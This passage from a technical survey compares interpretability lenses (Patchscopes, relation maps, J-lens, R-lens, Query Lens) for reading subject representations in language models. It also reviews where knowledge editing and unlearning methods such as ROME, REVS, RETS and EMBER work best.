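Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe a general method that uses the model itself to decode a hidden state. The researcher takes the state at position $i$ and layer $l$ while model $M$ reads a source prompt $S$, then inserts it at position $i^*$ and layer $l^*$ while model $M^*$ reads a target prompt $T$:

$$x_{i^*}^{l^*}(T, M^*) \leftarrow x_i^{l}(S, M)$$

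The second model, often the same as the first, then continues from there. The basic version requires no training. If $l^*$ is the last layer, only the output step remains, and this is the logit lens. If $l^*$ is earlier, the target prompt can elicit a name or description of whatever the inserted state represents. The answer can be several words long, so this method can recover a whole name like "Pietro Mennea".

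Researchers have used this method to study how models work out which entity a name refers to. Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test, described earlier, works the same way and showed that early-layer states often identify a word that has no token of its own.

The drawback is that the target run can do processing that the original run had not yet done. Suppose we take the state at "Music" after layer 3, insert it after layer 3 of a prompt that asks who owns the company, and get "Apple". The later MLP layers have processed the state much as they would have in the original run. The result shows that the state after layer 3 identifies Beats Music, but the model may not have recalled the owner until layer 10. Inserting the state at a later layer leaves fewer layers to process it, but the method may then fail because the attention layers that would normally read the state may already have run.

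Copying the state into every later layer at its new position, as in the earlier freezing experiment, can limit the extra processing. If the model still names the owner, it does so without further processing at that position. Even then, MLP layers at the final position could have retrieved the owner from a state that held only the company's identity.

### A linear map for one relation

Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, test whether a simple formula can go straight from the subject's state to the answer. Let $s$ be the state at the last subject token in some layer and $f(s)$ the last layer's state at the final position, for a fixed relation such as a country's capital. The function $f$ includes everything the model does in between. They approximate it by

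$$f(s) \approx \beta W s + b$$

To fit $W$ and $b$, they take a few example subjects $s_i$ and compute the Jacobian $J_i$ of $f$ at each one. This matrix records how much each entry of $f(s)$ changes when one entry of $s$ changes slightly. $W$ is the average of the $J_i$. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, show that the whole formula is equal to

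$$\operatorname{mean}_i f(s_i) \;+\; \beta\,\operatorname{mean}_i J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

The first term, the anchor, is the same for every subject, and the second depends on the subject being decoded. With β = 1, the anchor tends to dominate and the answer is much the same for every subject, so researchers usually choose a larger β.

A map is faithful if its top word matches the model's own answer. Rohweder and colleagues found that this happened in OLMo-3-7B for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. For company CEOs, no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6%, although GPT-J correctly named 69 of them. A model can therefore recall facts that these maps fail to recover, so a low score at some layer doesn't mean the subject's state lacks the information.

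A high score is more informative. A map trained on eight countries can't learn the capitals of all the others, so the state must already contain something that distinguishes France from Spain, though it need not be "Paris". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which discusses Gurnee and colleagues' work, raises the possibility that the vector for "Paris" is close to the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction. If so, the map could turn "France" into "Paris" before the model had looked up the capital.

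Relations with few possible answers can also produce misleadingly high scores. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo where people had studied, the first token of its answer was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always produced this token would match the model more than half the time without any information about the person.

They also tested what the two terms contribute, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model itself named all 22 capitals correctly, but the map gave only 12, and the anchor alone gave none. When they combined the anchor for "capital" with the subject term from the map for "largest city", they again got 12 capitals. The subject term seems to carry information useful for several relations, as the enrichment account would predict.

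This suggests that one can read the subject without specifying a relation. Rohweder and colleagues' entity lens keeps only the subject term. It averages the Jacobians of other subjects of the same type in the neutral prompt "... is known for", then applies the average to the state:

$$\mathrm{EL}(s) = \operatorname{mean}_i J_i\,s$$

For each relation in OLMo, they measured how highly the entity lens ranked the model's answers. Across 28 relations, these rankings had a correlation of 0.765 with the faithfulness of the relation-specific maps, compared with 0.21 for the logit lens. The logit lens did better in two of the other six models, including Qwen3 8B, where its correlation was 0.79 and the entity lens's was 0.62. The correlation for the attributes rate was close to zero or negative in all seven models, so a high attributes rate does not reliably indicate which relations a linear map can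 decode.

The entity lens can also show that a model has misidentified the subject. For the actor Barry Sobel, its top five words included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which Rohweder and colleagues trace to the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens gave "machining" and "CNC", as if the star were a machine tool. A curve tracking the correct answer for such a subject would be flat even with a perfect lens.

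In another version, the researchers subtracted the states of comparison subjects to bring out what was distinctive about each subject. This can remove the answer if the comparison subjects share it. For French speakers, the median rank of "French" was 47 when the comparison subjects spoke other languages but 665 when they all spoke French. The same could happen with any control that subtracts another subject's reading, so the comparison subjects should have different answers from the subject being studied.

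### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages over ordinary text instead of over one relation or type of subject. For each layer, they compute how a small change in the hidden state at position $t$ affects the last layer at that position and every later one:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_t^{l}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}_l(x) = \mathrm{Norm}(J_l\,x)\,W_U$$

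They fitted it on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

The J-lens is better suited than the logit lens to the last subject token because it includes effects on later positions, which the logit lens leaves out. "Apple" is an unlikely next word after "Music", but it may well come up later in the text, and attention heads can carry the information there. According to the review, J-lens variants restricted to the current position outperformed the logit lens only mildly. Still, $J_l$ averages over all kinds of text, so it doesn't isolate the heads used to answer a particular question.

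To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these steps better than the logit lens and the tuned lens in all six sets, but only modestly better than the logit lens on questions that chain two facts. On those questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate step changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions.

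In roughly the first third of the network, however, the J-lens was about as noisy as the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens may miss what the early states contain, or that those states may not yet contain anything that the model could put into words and that affects its output roughly linearly.

One of their experiments suggests that the model itself changes at about this depth, and that the boundary is not just an artefact of the J-lens. They mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and followed the resulting states without using a lens. In the early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From 38% of the network's depth onwards, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. This doesn't show that earlier states lack knowledge about a subject, because an early state could blend what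 the model knows about France and Spain just as it blends their names.

If the J-lens were equally noisy in the first third of Llama 3.1 8B, it would miss everything before about layer 11. In the freezing experiment, however, the subject was usually ready after about five layers. The depth at which the J-lens becomes readable varies between models. In the *MicroLens* test described earlier, it showed an intermediate fact about a fifth of the way through the network.

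Like the tuned lens, the J-lens can add associations the model has not yet computed. The review argues that this risk is smaller with a Jacobian, because a regression learns everything that tends to follow from a state, whereas a Jacobian measures the response to a change too small to set off new nonlinear processing. The argument holds only if the later processing has a threshold. Suppose an early state contains "France" with strength 0 or 1, and a later neuron adds "Europe" once the strength exceeds 0.5. A regression would learn to read "Europe" from the early state, but the Jacobian would not, because a tiny change at 0 or 1 has no effect on the neuron. If the later layer instead added "Europe" in proportion to the strength of "France", both methods would read "Europe" from the early state.

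### The R-lens and two replications

The R-lens is meant to make the J-lens clearer in early layers by simplifying how derivatives pass back through the network. It treats both the normalisation factor and each MLP activation's nonlinear factor as constants, and it halves the signal passed back where a gated MLP layer multiplies two branches. These changes should keep errors from building up across the many layers between an early state and the output.

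Readings appear earlier with the R-lens than with the J-lens. At "Jordan" in "The athlete Michael Jordan", the R-lens showed "basketball" in layer 4, whereas the J-lens showed it in layer 20. At "Verona", "Italy" ranked first around layer 5 with the R-lens but below 1,000th with the J-lens. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models tested. In most of the larger ones, removing the R-lens's directions from the first half of the layers lowered accuracy on two-step questions more than removing the J-lens's directions. This is evidence that the early layers hold relevant information, some of which the J-lens misses.

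However, the R-lens no longer measures the model's true sensitivity to a small change, and the lens itself could turn "Verona" into "Italy". One test is to apply the layer-5 lens to the raw embedding of "Verona", which no layer has processed. If "Italy" still ranks near the top, the lens is supplying the association. For "Michael Jordan", a useful control is "Jordan" after a different first name. If "basketball" appears there too, the reading may reflect the surname more than the person.

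Replications of the J-lens have had mixed results. In a test on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium with 60 prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's own next word higher than the J-lens did in every layer but one, where they practically tied. The J-lens also did worse at predicting words up to five positions ahead, which is closer to its purpose. It was fitted on only 30 sequences, but refitting on 150 in the smaller model changed little. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a J-lens fitted on ten sequences beat the other two lenses, so sample size may not be the explanation. Leaving out the first positions of each sequence when fitting improved the J-lens's ranks in early layers about twentyfold, but the logit lens still did better in every layer.

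Predicting the next word is an unfavourable test for the J-lens, since it was also the worst of the three lenses at this in Sonnet. The GPT-2 test did not look for intermediate steps or attributes of a subject, so it leaves open whether the J-lens can read subjects in GPT-2. But the result means that anyone using the J-lens there should first check that it works.

The review also reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 sequences. The lens worked on typos and on prompts in several languages but failed on poetry and arithmetic. On questions that chain two facts, replacing the intermediate answer (for example, France with Italy) changed the model's answer less than replacing the final answer directly. The reviewers suspect that their questions were too easy and that pairs like "France" and "Paris" were linearly related. If so, "France" could appear in a reading even though the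 model never used it as a separate step.

### Query Lens

The lenses above mainly read whole hidden states. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) instead reads single directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Like an MLP neuron, each feature has a key $k$ and a value $v$.

Query Lens reads both of them. If $J^{(m)}$ is the Jacobian of layer $m$'s updates and $I$ the identity matrix, the scores for a feature in layer $l$ are

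$$s_{\text{value}} = W_U^{\top}\Big[\prod_{m>l}\big(I + J^{(m)}\big)\Big]v, \qquad s_{\text{key}}^{\top} = k^{\top}\Big[\prod_{m\le l}\big(I + J^{(m)}\big)\Big]\hat E$$

The value score estimates which output words the feature promotes after later layers process it. Keeping only the identity matrices would give the logit lens. The key score estimates which input tokens would activate the feature most. $\hat E$ is a version of the embedding matrix in which each column represents replacing the current token with another.

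Lee and colleagues tested the value scores by switching features on and recording the 25 words that each one promoted most. In GPT-2 Small, Query Lens's top 25 contained 15.2% of these words on average, compared with 12.6% for the logit lens and 12.0% for the tuned lens. The gap was larger for the key scores, whose top 25 tokens covered 39.3% of the tokens that most strongly activated a feature in real sentences, compared with 7.8% for projecting the key directly.

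The tuned lens did poorly on single features because it was trained on whole hidden states, which combine many features and so are very different from a single one. Applying a tuned lens to one layer's MLP output could cause the same problem.

Value scores were least accurate for features in early layers, since their effects have to pass through nearly the whole network to reach the output. Key scores were most accurate there, because the input is only a few layers away. The same calculation should work for MLP neurons. It could show that an early neuron responds to "Music", for example, but not what the model recalls as a result. Query Lens also computes its Jacobians on a particular reference input, so a feature may get different scores in different sentences.

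### Choosing a lens for subject processing

The right lens depends on what one wants to locate at the last subject token.

| Question | Lens | Control |
|---|---|---|
| When can the model's own output step read the word? | Logit lens | The same word at unrelated subjects |
| When does the state identify the right entity? | *Patchscopes* | The last part of the name on its own |
| When can a simple map read the answer to one relation? | Relation-specific map | The anchor alone, then another subject's state |
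| When does the state favour words that may be useful later? | J-lens or R-lens | Raw embeddings, or the same surname with another first name |
| Which tokens activate an early neuron? | Query Lens, key score | Sentences that activate the neuron strongly |

The logit lens is a good place to start because it needs no fitting, adds no learned associations, and gives readings that are the easiest to compare with those in earlier studies. The tuned lens is more useful at the final position, where its training target is the answer. But even there it can show the answer too early, and Kim and colleagues found the logit lens better at identifying when an answer had formed.

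If the logit lens curve is flat in the early layers but intervening on those layers changes the answer, the J-lens or R-lens may show what they contain. When two lenses first show a word at different layers, it is best to report both layers. If the R-lens shows "Apple" from layer 7 and the logit lens shows it from layer 22, for example, one can test the earlier reading by replacing the MLP outputs in layers 1 to 7 with those from a prompt about a similar company and checking whether "Apple" disappears from the R-lens reading and from the model's answer. If only the reading changes, the model may recall the owner in another way.

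## Using a layer range to edit or remove a fact

In Llama 3.1 8B, the layers where a fact is readable, the layers where the model computes it, and the layers where a change works best seem to be far apart. Researchers who want to change a fact often treat them as the same range, reasoning that if the model processes the fact in certain layers, those are the layers to change.

| Question | Measurement | Result in Llama 3.1 8B |
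|---|---|---|
| Where is the fact readable? | Project MLP outputs at the last subject token | Attributes are clearest from layer 30 onwards |
| Where does the model compute it? | Freeze the subject's hidden state and check the answer | The subject is usually ready after about 5 layers |
| Where does a change work best? | Change different layers and test the resulting models | *ZeroUnlearn* settled on middle layers, including layer 19 |

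The first two rows repeat results described earlier. The third comes from different facts and an instruction-tuned version of the model, so the comparison is only rough.

### Whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer for their editing method, ROME. It changes the second matrix $W$ of one MLP layer. Let $c$ be the vector of coefficients at the last subject token, so that the layer's output there is $Wc$ (ignoring the bias). ROME first finds an output $m^*$ that makes the model give the new answer. It then replaces $W$ with

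$$W' = W + \frac{(m^* - Wc)\,(C^{-1}c)^{\top}}{c^{\top}C^{-1}c}$$

The matrix $C$ records which coefficients tend to occur together in ordinary text. The new matrix turns $c$ into exactly $m^*$, while changing the layer's outputs for ordinary text as little as possible. In the 28-layer GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6 by default because tracing effects are large in the early layers on average.

In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit that fact. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, restoring five MLP layers at a time. They then used ROME to replace each answer with a false one, editing nine different layers in turn. If $p$ is the probability of the false answer, the score for an edit is the share of the possible increase that it achieved:

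$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well away from layer 6, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits to layer 6 still achieved an average score of 99%. They worked no better for facts with a strong tracing effect at that layer, and the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

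The researchers also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. However, ROME scored above 96% in every layer tested except the last, layer 28, so most of the variance probably comes from failed edits in that layer, which leaves tracing little to explain. The results for paraphrased prompts are more informative because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, yet adding the tracing effect raised this by just 2.4 points.

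The conclusion also held when Hase and colleagues used knockouts instead of tracing, when they measured effects only at the last subject token, and when they switched to GPT-2. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

The mismatch may arise because tracing and editing are different tasks. Tracing recovers a correct answer from a noisy subject, whereas ROME inserts a false answer for an intact one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other kinds of edit. When they erased facts by lowering the probability of the correct answer, tracing explained at most 0.3 points of additional variance.

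Fact Forcing was the editing task most similar to tracing, because the edit has to make the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings. It has little practical use, but it showed the strongest link between tracing effects and edit success. With fine-tuning of five layers at a time, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance in edit success from 63.4% to 66.6%. Even for this task, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

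Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information from other layers. This is plausible because each layer adds its output to a running sum. Suppose layer 5 adds (3, 0), which favours "Paris", and an edit makes layer 12 add (−3, 3). The sum is then (0, 3), which favours "Rome", even though layer 12 did not contribute to the original fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

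Tracing was still useful for choosing a position, since ROME works better at the last subject token than at other tokens. Meng and colleagues also used the average tracing curve to find a layer that works well, though they would also have found one by trying several layers on a sample of facts.

The study did not test vocabulary projection, but the same doubt applies to it, because a projection describes the model's ordinary processing and an editor needs to know what the model will do with different weights. Showing that projection helps with editing would require editing each fact in several layers and checking whether its projected scores predict success better than the layer number alone. The closest evidence is that Kim and colleagues succeeded in choosing a layer for each input, but their result concerns the final position.

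### Removing knowledge from a known location

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, chose where a model stored new knowledge, so if localisation failed to help, the reason could not be that current methods find the wrong place. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct, with the invented authors from the TOFU dataset.

The researchers used three existing localisation methods, each of which ranks the MLP value vectors by their relevance to the knowledge to be removed. For each method, they trained the model to forget that knowledge while updating only the top 10% of vectors. As a control, they updated a random 10%. They scored the trade-off between forgetting and keeping other knowledge as the area under a curve, where higher is better. In OLMo, random vectors scored 0.582 and the three methods scored between 0.508 and 0.542. In Llama, random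 vectors and the best method were nearly equal, at 0.529 and 0.525.

The controlled experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune the whole model on the 90% of the data that it should keep.
2. Pick 10% of the value vectors at random and train only those on the remaining data, so that the new knowledge can be stored nowhere else.
3. Make the model forget that data by updating either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

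Updating the right vectors instead of the wrong ones made almost no difference. Lee and colleagues compared the two using four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, giving 16 comparisons. The right vectors had the better average in nine of them and the wrong vectors in seven, and every p-value was above 0.3. With five runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but the average trade-off scores never differed by more than 0.007.

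Most unlearning methods train only on the model's final output, so they might not make use of a correct location. To test this, the researchers trained Llama so that each layer's MLP outputs would match those of the model from step 1, which had never seen the data to be forgotten. The wrong vectors could reproduce these outputs about as well as the right ones.

However, both sets of vectors were scattered across the whole network, so the experiment doesn't show whether the choice of layers matters, only that the choice of vectors hardly does. To test the effect of layers, one could confine new knowledge to layers 5 to 9, then compare unlearning in those layers with unlearning in layers 20 to 24. The artificial storage in step 2 may also differ from how knowledge is stored when training updates every weight.

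### Editing neurons by the rank of a word

Vocabulary projection can guide a successful change when the target is a specific token. *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) uses it to remove email addresses, web addresses and social security numbers that a model has memorised. For each string, it suppresses the two rarest tokens, since nobody can reconstruct the string without them.

At the position that predicts such a token, REVS projects every layer's MLP output and selects the layers where the token ranks above a threshold. In each of these layers, it takes the neurons with the largest coefficients (the top 1,000 in Llama-3-8B) and starts with those whose value vectors rank the token highest. It then edits each value vector $v$ through its projected scores:

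$$s = v\,W_U, \qquad s_t \leftarrow \text{a low value}, \qquad v' = s\,W_U^{+}$$

Here $t$ is the target token and $W_U^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the unembedding matrix, which converts scores back into the vector that matches them most closely. The match isn't exact because a value vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary, so REVS adjusts the low value until the token ranks around 105,000th of 128,256 in the edited vector. It then edits more neurons until the token has dropped to about rank 750 in the layer's output, or until it has edited 45 neurons in that layer, the limit for email addresses.

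In Llama-3-8B, REVS scored 62 out of 100 on email addresses, compared with 50 for the best of six other methods. The score combines how well the model forgets the targeted strings with how well it still reproduces other memorised strings. On web addresses, REVS scored 44 and the next best method 28. In GPT-J, REVS led by only 81 to 79 on email addresses. As a side effect of the edits, Llama could reproduce only 66% of the email addresses and 31% of the web addresses it was supposed to keep.

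In GPT-J, projecting value vectors onto the vocabulary helped choose neurons, but less than the neurons' coefficients did. Choosing by the token's rank in the value vector scored 22.4, choosing by the coefficient scored 68.8, and combining the two scored 75.2. Rank alone probably did poorly because a neuron that strongly favours a token has no effect on a prompt that doesn't activate it. The comparison concerns neurons within layers, so it doesn't show whether choosing the layers by rank helped.

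Ashuach and colleagues also tried to recover the removed tokens by projecting the hidden state after every layer and checking the tokens with the 100 highest and lowest scores. REVS generally resisted this well, but the test favours methods like REVS that directly lower a token's projected rank. A trained probe might still find the information, and they leave that test to future work.

Memorised strings are also an easier case for projection than facts, because REVS projects the hidden state at the position where the model is about to output the token. For facts, a high score at the last subject token may not affect the answer.

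### Editing before the model has read the question

Editing at the last subject token has another drawback. The token's hidden state doesn't depend on the text that follows, and neither do the coefficients $c$ in ROME's formula. The edit therefore applies the full change $m^* - Wc$ to both "Beats Music is owned by" and "Beats Music was founded in".

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measure the damage this does in *Relation Also Knows*. For example, after ROME changes the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to Britain, the model also gives British-related answers to questions about his wife. The researchers tested whether the model still preferred the original answer to the newly inserted one for other facts about each edited subject. The unedited models passed every time by design, but GPT-2 passed in only 41.1% of cases after ROME edits.

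To find a better place, they repeated causal tracing with noise in the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. In GPT-2, restoring an output at the last relation token, which was also the final position, raised the answer's probability by 2.23 points on average. Restoring one at any other type of position raised it by at most 0.06 points on average. They then projected the hidden states at the last relation token and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were typical answers for the relation. The share rose until layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off.

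Their method, RETS, therefore edits the MLP in layer 36 at the final position, where the model has processed both the subject and the relation. An edit there could change the same relation for other subjects. To limit this, RETS adds the coefficients from prompts about other subjects to $C$, so that the update avoids directions those prompts share. The table shows how often the edited models passed each test.

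| Model | Method | Other facts about the subject | Paraphrased prompts | Same relation, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ROME | 41.1% | 96.4% | 76.0% |
| GPT-2 | RETS | 78.5% | 71.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 48.5% | 99.0% | 79.4% |
| GPT-J | RETS | 83.3% | 74.2% | 65.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | ROME | 53.6% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama-2 7B | RETS | 83.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% |

RETS preserves the subject's other facts much better, but its edits generalize less well to paraphrases and spread more to other subjects. Without the extra constraint, GPT-2's score for other subjects was only 35.1%. The best place to edit depends on which side effects matter most. Liu and colleagues see the results as support for their account of how models process relations. But RETS changes the position, the layer and the update rule together, and a successful edit doesn't establish where the model originally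 did the computation.

### Avoiding the layers with the strongest effect

Side effects can override a localisation result. *ZeroUnlearn* aimed to change the layers with the largest traced effects, but it avoided the lowest layers of the Llama models because edits there damaged general abilities. The paper gives no figures for this damage, so it is unclear how large it was or whether early edits would have removed the facts more thoroughly.

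The method instead changes the second matrix in each of three middle MLP layers. These layers are chosen for their effect at the final position, but the coefficients for the update come from the last subject token.

Removing facts this way worked well on one dataset and poorly on another. In Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers used a gradient-based version of the method to remove 1,000 CounterFact facts at once. The average probability of the original answer fell from 22.1% to zero, and from 19.6% to 5.1% on paraphrased prompts. Accuracy on neighbouring facts also fell, from 20.6% to 12.4%. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, the probability of the original answer fell only from 33.8% to 25.3%. The CounterFact result fits the idea that one layer can override another, which would allow an edit to succeed outside the layers that normally process the subject.

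### Knowledge left in the embeddings

A layer range also leaves out the embedding matrix, but the embeddings of a name's tokens already contain some attributes of what it names. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, found that erasure is easier to reverse if the embeddings stay intact. They tried to remove 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and World War II, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

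Their method, EMBER, collects the tokens in 300 sentences about a concept and 300 unrelated ones. It approximates each token's embedding as a sum of a few directions $z_i$ that it shares with other tokens, weighted by coefficients $Y_{i,t}$. It then finds the directions that belong mainly to the concept's tokens, has a language model check them, and subtracts them:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

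The set $F$ contains the concept's directions, and δ controls the strength of the edit. For "Harry", the aim is to remove the link to Harry Potter but keep the link to Prince Harry. EMBER edited at most 174 tokens per concept in Llama, or about 0.14% of the vocabulary.

EMBER's edits to the embeddings had a large effect even without changes to any MLP layer. They lowered Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concepts from 84.4% to 45.8% (guessing gives 25%). Adding random noise of the same size to the same embeddings lowered it only to 76.9%.

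Suslik and colleagues also combined EMBER with methods that remove knowledge from MLP layers. To test how well the removal lasted, they fine-tuned the edited models on a few paragraphs about each concept, then asked different questions about it. The table shows Llama's accuracy before and after this relearning. RMU and CRISP are existing methods, and SNMF is the researchers' own method for editing MLP layers.

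| Method | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU seemed to work equally well with and without EMBER immediately after erasure. A difference appeared only after relearning, so a layer range that looks best in an immediate test may leave much of the knowledge easy to recover.

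The embeddings may not have stored the missing facts. EMBER may instead stop the model from recognising the concept's words, so that it can't reach facts stored in later layers. Relearning would then be harder because the training paragraphs contain the same damaged words. Some of those words did become harder for the models to use in other contexts. For example, after EMBER and SNMF had removed Valentine's Day from Llama, the model repeated itself in a loop when asked for a romantic film. EMBER also edits only tokens from English text, so a concept's name in another language may still work. Asking about a concept in another language, or describing it in English without the edited words, would help show whether the facts are gone or just harder to reach.
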